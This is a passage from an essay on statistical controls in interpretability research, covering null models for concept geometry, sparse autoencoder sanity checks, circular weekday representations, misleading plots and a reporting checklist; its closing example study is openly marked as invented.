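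Word statistics offer a simpler explanation for hierarchical geometry than a special mechanism in the model. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that words closer together in WordNet tend to appear near each other more often in Wikipedia. They fitted a formula in which this tendency falls exponentially with distance in the hierarchy, and built artificial word vectors from the formula alone. For these vectors, the split-sample test gave cosines near 0 for true parents, as in Gemma, and clearly different values for shuffled parents.

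These artificial vectors are not a null control for hierarchy, because the formula uses WordNet distances. They show that pairwise similarity is enough to produce the pattern, without any mechanism that keeps "animal" separate from "mammal". Nava and Wyart accept that the geometry is real but dispute only the explanation.

They also tested a more detailed prediction, that the leading principal components divide a hierarchy from coarse to fine. For example, one component separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Gemma's unembedding vectors matched this prediction better than two kinds of shuffled data. One shuffle reassigned vectors across the whole vocabulary, while the other only rearranged the 15 words within each small tree. The second comparison rules out an explanation based only on which words are in the tree. The match was much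 weaker in middle-layer activations of Gemma and Llama, though still better than chance.

The evidence that whitening gives the right geometry is thin. When Park and colleagues centred Gemma's vectors without whitening them, the orthogonality disappeared. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the dispute is therefore about which inner product the orthogonality claim relies on. A general linear change of coordinates alters angles, so the claim is about the vectors together with a chosen inner product, and that choice needs its own support.

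Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether whitening helps to predict a concept's direction in one language from its direction in another. They made the predictions by rotating one set of vectors to match the other, and compared real whitening with a fake version that had the same variances along random directions. Across 68 combinations of model and language pair, real whitening beat plain rotation 50.3 per cent of the time, and fake whitening did so 51.0 per cent of the time. The real directions gave no advantage, but both results were close to chance, so the task may not be a sensitive test of the inner product that whitening defines.

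In the same study, Acharya and colleagues took concepts such as male–female, averaged the differences between the unembedding vectors of paired words, and measured how much of the result lay along high-variance directions. As a null, they used the differences between 1,000 random pairs of tokens. Their score is positive if a difference lies mostly along high-variance directions and negative if it lies mostly along the others.

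| Model | Random pairs | Concept pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.095 | +0.046 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.124 | +0.103 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.117 | +0.073 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.071 | +0.056 |

Concept pairs therefore differ from random pairs before any whitening, and they differ along the directions that whitening shrinks. Random tokens are often rare words or fragments, so frequency-matched pairs would be a stronger control.

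### Each control removes one explanation

Critics and defenders could both cite random data because their random data preserved different properties. A shuffled vocabulary passed the orthogonality test when the child and parent concepts shared all their words, but failed when their words were sampled independently.

| Control | Explanation it removes | Explanation it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random parent | Any two concept vectors would pass the test | The child's words are also the parent's words |
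| Shuffled vectors, all words | None here, since the shuffled data also pass | Shared membership produces the result |
| Shuffled vectors, independent samples | Whitening, dimension and shared membership produce the result | The parent's words share a component |
| Words shuffled within each parent | The shared component produces the result | Similarity between words follows the hierarchy |
| Artificial vectors from co-occurrence | None if they also pass, as they did | Word statistics produce the hierarchy without a special mechanism |

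## Choosing the control and writing up the result

The right null depends on the claim, as the dispute over concept hierarchies showed. It should remove only the claimed structure and keep everything else that could produce the result.

| Null | Keeps | Destroys | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian vectors with equal variances | The number of vectors and dimensions | Norms, shared offset, covariance and any link to the inputs | The result needs more than high dimension and the method of analysis |
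| Gaussian vectors with the data's mean and covariance | Also the offset, oversized coordinates and effective dimension | Clusters, rings and any link to the inputs | The vectors form a shape that their covariance does not explain |
| Shuffled labels | Every vector | The match between vectors and labels | The geometry reflects the labels |
| Shuffled order | Every vector | The sequence | A path depends on the order of its points |
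| Untrained network | The inputs and the architecture | Everything the network learned | Training produced the structure |

Some claims need a specific null, such as random walks for PCA of ordered data, permuted pairings for comparisons between networks, or shuffled unembeddings for concept vectors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests re-randomising a single block, using a partly trained checkpoint, or rotating the activation vectors at random. A rotation preserves every norm, distance and angle, so it can test only claims about individual coordinates or about how later layers use the vectors.

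With B draws from the null, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 draws cannot give a p-value below 0.048. A study that makes 100 comparisons and divides its threshold of 0.05 by 100 needs a p-value of 0.0005 or lower, which takes at least 1,999 draws.

### Why a weak null makes everything significant

In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) studied small networks that learn to solve equations from physics, such as the one for the spread of heat. They asked whether a network's activations follow physical quantities, such as the steepness of the solution, across a grid of positions and times. Among other tools, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of only some of the directions in a large learned set. Each direction, together with the inputs that activate it, is called a feature.

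Every quantity passed by more than five standard deviations when the null was made by shuffling its values across the grid. This test is too easy to pass because shuffling destroys smoothness. With 4,000 grid points, correlations with a shuffled field have a standard deviation of about 0.016. Neighbouring points in a smooth field have nearly the same value, so the 4,000 points may carry far less information than 4,000 independent ones. If they carry only as much as 20 independent points, two unrelated smooth fields will typically have a correlation of about 0.23 in size, which is 14 standard deviations under the shuffled null.

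Patil and colleagues therefore used a stricter null, made of five untrained networks and 15 networks trained on other equations. Only 13 of 25 quantities exceeded the null's 95th percentile when measured by the best-matching feature, and 16 did when measured by a linear readout of the whole layer. None of the three heat quantities passed the feature test, although the heat network's error was 0.1 per cent. The heat solution is so smooth that any network of the same shape represents it well.

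Other quantities easily beat the null. In a network trained on Burgers' equation, which describes a forming shock wave, a linear readout explained 66 per cent of the variance of the diffusion term, compared with 7 per cent at the null's 95th percentile. The team then wrote down five predictions before training networks on three new equations, and all five held. One of them, a negative control, was that the size of the solution would not clearly beat the null.

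Beating even this null does not show that a network works. One network had an error of 98 per cent when solving its equation for a fast-moving wave, yet all four of its quantities passed with features.

### Planting a structure to find

A method may find nothing in the data because it cannot detect the structure in question. To test this, a researcher can plant a known structure in null data and run the same analysis.

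Suppose we add a ring to 100 Gaussian vectors in 4,096 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 per coordinate. PCA begins to detect the ring only when its radius exceeds about 3.6. A ring of radius 3 would be visible in its own plane, but the leading components would miss it. With 1,000 vectors, the threshold falls to about 2. A report that PCA found no ring should therefore give the radius of the smallest added ring that PCA did detect.

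Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each synthetic activation vector from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with the correct number of features, on the vectors. When some directions were much more common than others, all four autoencoders explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the planted directions, mostly those that occurred most often, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

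When all the planted directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, so they were recoverable. Another autoencoder design, BatchTopK, found only three of the 3,200 but still explained about 67 per cent of the variance. Explained variance, the usual measure of reconstruction, therefore did not show that BatchTopK had missed the rest.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

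In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. One random version used the weights from before training. Two others replaced each trained weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, and one of these kept the trained token embeddings.

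To score each feature, the team had a language model describe it from texts that activate it, then use the description to judge whether markers in other examples pointed to the right tokens. They scored 100 features per autoencoder. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. The gap between the two was wider in the smallest models. Scores were near chance in a further control that gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random embedding.

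On several measures, random weights matched to the trained weights' mean and variance gave results closer to the trained model's than the original starting weights did. Matched noise is the stricter null because it accounts for the size of the weights, which affects how activations grow through the layers.

The likely explanation is that many features in a random network respond to a single token. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* pointed out that such features are the easiest to describe, since "activates on this token" predicts well when they activate. Heap and colleagues found support for this explanation when they measured how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in the trained models, but in the random ones it was usually smaller and did not grow.

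Earlier comparisons had found clearer differences between trained and random models. Anthropic tested a one-layer model with random weights in 2023 and found many single-token features, but could not make sense of most of the others. In a study of chess, sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues show that a high average score is weak evidence of learning, because single-token features count as much towards it as abstract ones. They do not claim that the features of trained models are meaningless.

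### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. They froze either the features' directions or the weights that determine when each feature is active at random values. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. Most of the experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

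| Score | What it measures | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | How well the features rebuild the activation vectors | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | Whether a description of a feature predicts which texts activate it | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | Whether one feature identifies a concept such as sentiment | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | Whether changing features alters one fact and leaves others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

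The soft-frozen autoencoder came closest overall, but it is less random than its name suggests and could learn a great deal about the real features. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, a cosine of 0.6 is 29 standard deviations above chance.

Fixing the directions completely had a larger effect. At one setting, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and in another design the causal editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. The sparse probing score hardly changed, and at one setting it was 0.70 for both trained and fixed directions. Sparse probing is therefore the least informative of the three scores about whether the learned directions matter.

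Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, but they do not reject the method. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) shows that better scores are possible. It compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations on two sets of labelled images. Scores based on matching features to the labels clearly separated the trained autoencoders from these controls, while a widely used score of whether each feature has a single meaning barely did.

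### Searching until the weekdays line up

Sparse probing searches a large set of features for the best one for each concept. The autoencoders for Gemma had 73,728 features. If all of them were unrelated to a concept and their scores were normally distributed, the best score would still be about 4.3 standard deviations above the average.

Searching over planes has the same effect. Suppose we project one vector for each day of the week onto a plane and read the days in order around their centre. Seven items can be arranged around a circle in 6! = 720 orders, or 360 if we ignore direction. If the vectors are random, every order is equally likely.

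Seven random vectors projected onto a random plane fall in calendar order with probability 1/360, so a search of 600 planes finds 600/360 ≈ 1.7 such planes on average. If the planes are independent, the chance of finding at least one is 81 per cent. Twelve months have 11!/2 = 19,958,400 possible orders, so the chance that a random plane shows them in calendar order is about 1 in 20 million, and a search of 600 planes would find 0.00003 such planes on average.

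An accidental order will appear again when the plane is tested on new sentences, because the average vector for each day will be in much the same place. As with other searches over axes, the null must repeat the whole search, with the names of the seven days shuffled. If most of the 360 possible orders appear in some plane, finding the calendar order means little.

Two good ways to avoid the search are to fix the plane in advance and to find the shortest closed path through the seven points in the full space, which needs no plane. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) used the shortest-path check on the language models they studied, and the path followed calendar order every time they fitted a ring. For a single layer chosen beforehand, the p-value would be 1/360, or about 0.003.

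### The evidence for circular weekdays and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) is the main source for the claim that language models represent days of the week and months in circles. Engels and colleagues grouped sparse-autoencoder features with similar directions into clusters, rebuilt the activation vectors from one cluster at a time, and looked for shapes in the principal components. They also checked that the method recovers multi-dimensional features planted in synthetic data. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days and months fell in calendar order.

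The search covered 1,000 clusters in GPT-2 and up to four planes per cluster, but only the planes of weekday clusters could show the weekdays. If each of GPT-2's 12 layers and the three Mistral layers had one such cluster with four planes, there would be 60 planes. The expected number of chance hits would then be 0.17 for weekdays and about 0.000003 for months. Chance could therefore explain a single weekday circle, but not the months.

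An automatic score was less decisive. Engels and colleagues scored each cluster by how hard it was to split its points into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. The circles for days, months and years, which the team had already identified by eye, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of the 1,000 clusters. The team could not say whether the other high-scoring clusters also had a meaning.

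To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". They took the first five principal components of the activation vectors and fitted two axes on which the days formed a circle. They then moved the vector for one day to another day's place on the circle, set everything outside that plane to its average, and measured how far the model's answer shifted.

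The circular fit is weak evidence by itself. Seven averages vary in at most six directions, so if the five components are among those six, they would on average explain 5/6 (83 per cent) of the variance in a circle with the days in a random order. For months the figure is 5/11 (45 per cent). The intervention is much stronger evidence. In early layers, moving the point on the circle changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector, and usually more than replacing all five components. Repeating the intervention with axes fitted to the days in a shuffled order would be a further control.

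The interventions show that the model uses information about the day in the plane, but not that it calculates by moving round the circle. GPT-2 has the same circles but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, about as many as guessing among the seven days would.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B solves such problems by ordinary addition. For six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation vector from a month problem into a plain addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases, and it never answered with a month. At the last token, where the addition takes place, they could not reliably find a circle until several layers after the answer began to form. These results are compatible with the earlier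 interventions, because changing the day at its own token changes the number the model later adds. But they contradict the view that the circle is the basic unit of the calculation, at least in this model.

The evidence that the gaps between days on the circle represent intermediate times is also weaker than it first seemed. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early" moved a day's vector towards the previous day, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but explicit clock times moved the vectors by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

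They then moved the vector halfway towards the next or previous day, which changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same length along a "late–early" direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. These controls are good evidence that the model stores the time of day elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues accept that the circular arrangement is real, but interpret it as seven separate states rather than a continuous scale.

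### Drawing choices that mislead

A sound analysis can still produce a misleading figure. If one axis covers 10 units and the other covers 2 over the same length on the page, the plot stretches the second axis fivefold relative to the first. An ellipse can then look like a circle, and a direction 11 degrees from the first axis appears at 45 degrees. In Hollowell's emotion study, PC1 holds about twice as much variance as PC2, so the cloud of points is 1.4 times as long as it is wide, which scaling each axis to fill a square would hide. Stretching does not change the order of points around their centre, but the plot no longer shows how round their arrangement is.

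Each axis should also show its share of the variance, next to the share under the null. A plot of later components should come with a description of the earlier ones. In GPT-2, for example, the weekday circle appears in the second and third components of its cluster. The first component is an "intensity" direction that changes the circle's radius, so Engels and colleagues suggest that the full shape is closer to a cone.

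Colours and outlines can make groups seem more separate than they are. Cashman and colleagues found that many papers draw circles around clusters or add ellipses for 95 per cent confidence. Such an ellipse may cover 95 per cent of the points or show the uncertainty of their mean. For a group of 100 points, the second kind is a tenth as wide, so two heavily overlapping groups can have ellipses that do not touch. The caption should state which kind is used. Drawing the points in a single colour, and then in the original colours with shuffled labels, will show how much of the grouping comes from the colouring. Plotting the points in random order prevents the last group from covering the others.

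Nine of the 71 papers in Cashman and colleagues' survey used three-dimensional plots. On the page, each is a flat projection from a chosen viewpoint, so rotating the plot to find a good view is another search over planes. As the viewpoint moves, the order of seven points around the centre can change only when two of them line up with the centre. These alignments divide the possible viewpoints into 141 regions, counting mirror images once. The probability that seven random points show the calendar order from some angle is therefore at most 141/360, or 39 per cent. Using a fixed viewpoint, or flat plots of all three pairs of axes, avoids the problem.

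### A reporting checklist

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks authors to say whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open. For a geometric result, a report should:

1. Name the model, layer and token positions, and say what happened to first tokens and other outliers.
2. List every processing step in order, including averaging, centring, normalising and whitening.
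3. Give the formula for each measure and its value for random data.
4. Give the number of vectors, the number of dimensions and the effective dimension.
5. Say what each null keeps and destroys, how many draws it used, and whether it went through every step.
6. Count all the layers, planes, features, settings and random seeds examined, including those that showed nothing.
7. Say which data determined the axes and which data the plot shows.
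8. Report the smallest planted structure that the method found.
9. Draw linear projections with equal scales, and state the variance shares and the choice of viewpoint.
10. Describe any intervention and its controls, or say that the study did not test whether the model uses the structure.

The following paragraph shows how this might look in practice. The study and all its numbers are invented.

> We tested whether a language model arranges the weekdays in calendar order. We recorded its 4,096-dimensional residual stream after layer 10 at the weekday token in 1,400 sentences, 200 for each day, none of which began with the weekday. We averaged the vectors for each day and centred the seven averages without normalising them. Before looking at the data, we chose the layer and the test, which was whether the shortest closed path through the averages in the full space followed calendar order.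 It did (p = 1/360 ≈ 0.003). We later examined the other 31 layers and found the same order in 19, but we do not count these as independent evidence. None of 20 untrained networks showed the order at layer 10. When we planted a ring of half the observed radius in Gaussian vectors with the data's covariance, the test recovered it in 95 of 100 trials. The figure shows the second and third principal components of the averages at equal scale. They explain 24 and 19 per cent of the variance. The first component, which explains 31 per cent, follows word frequency. We did not intervene on the model, so we do not know whether it uses this arrangement.
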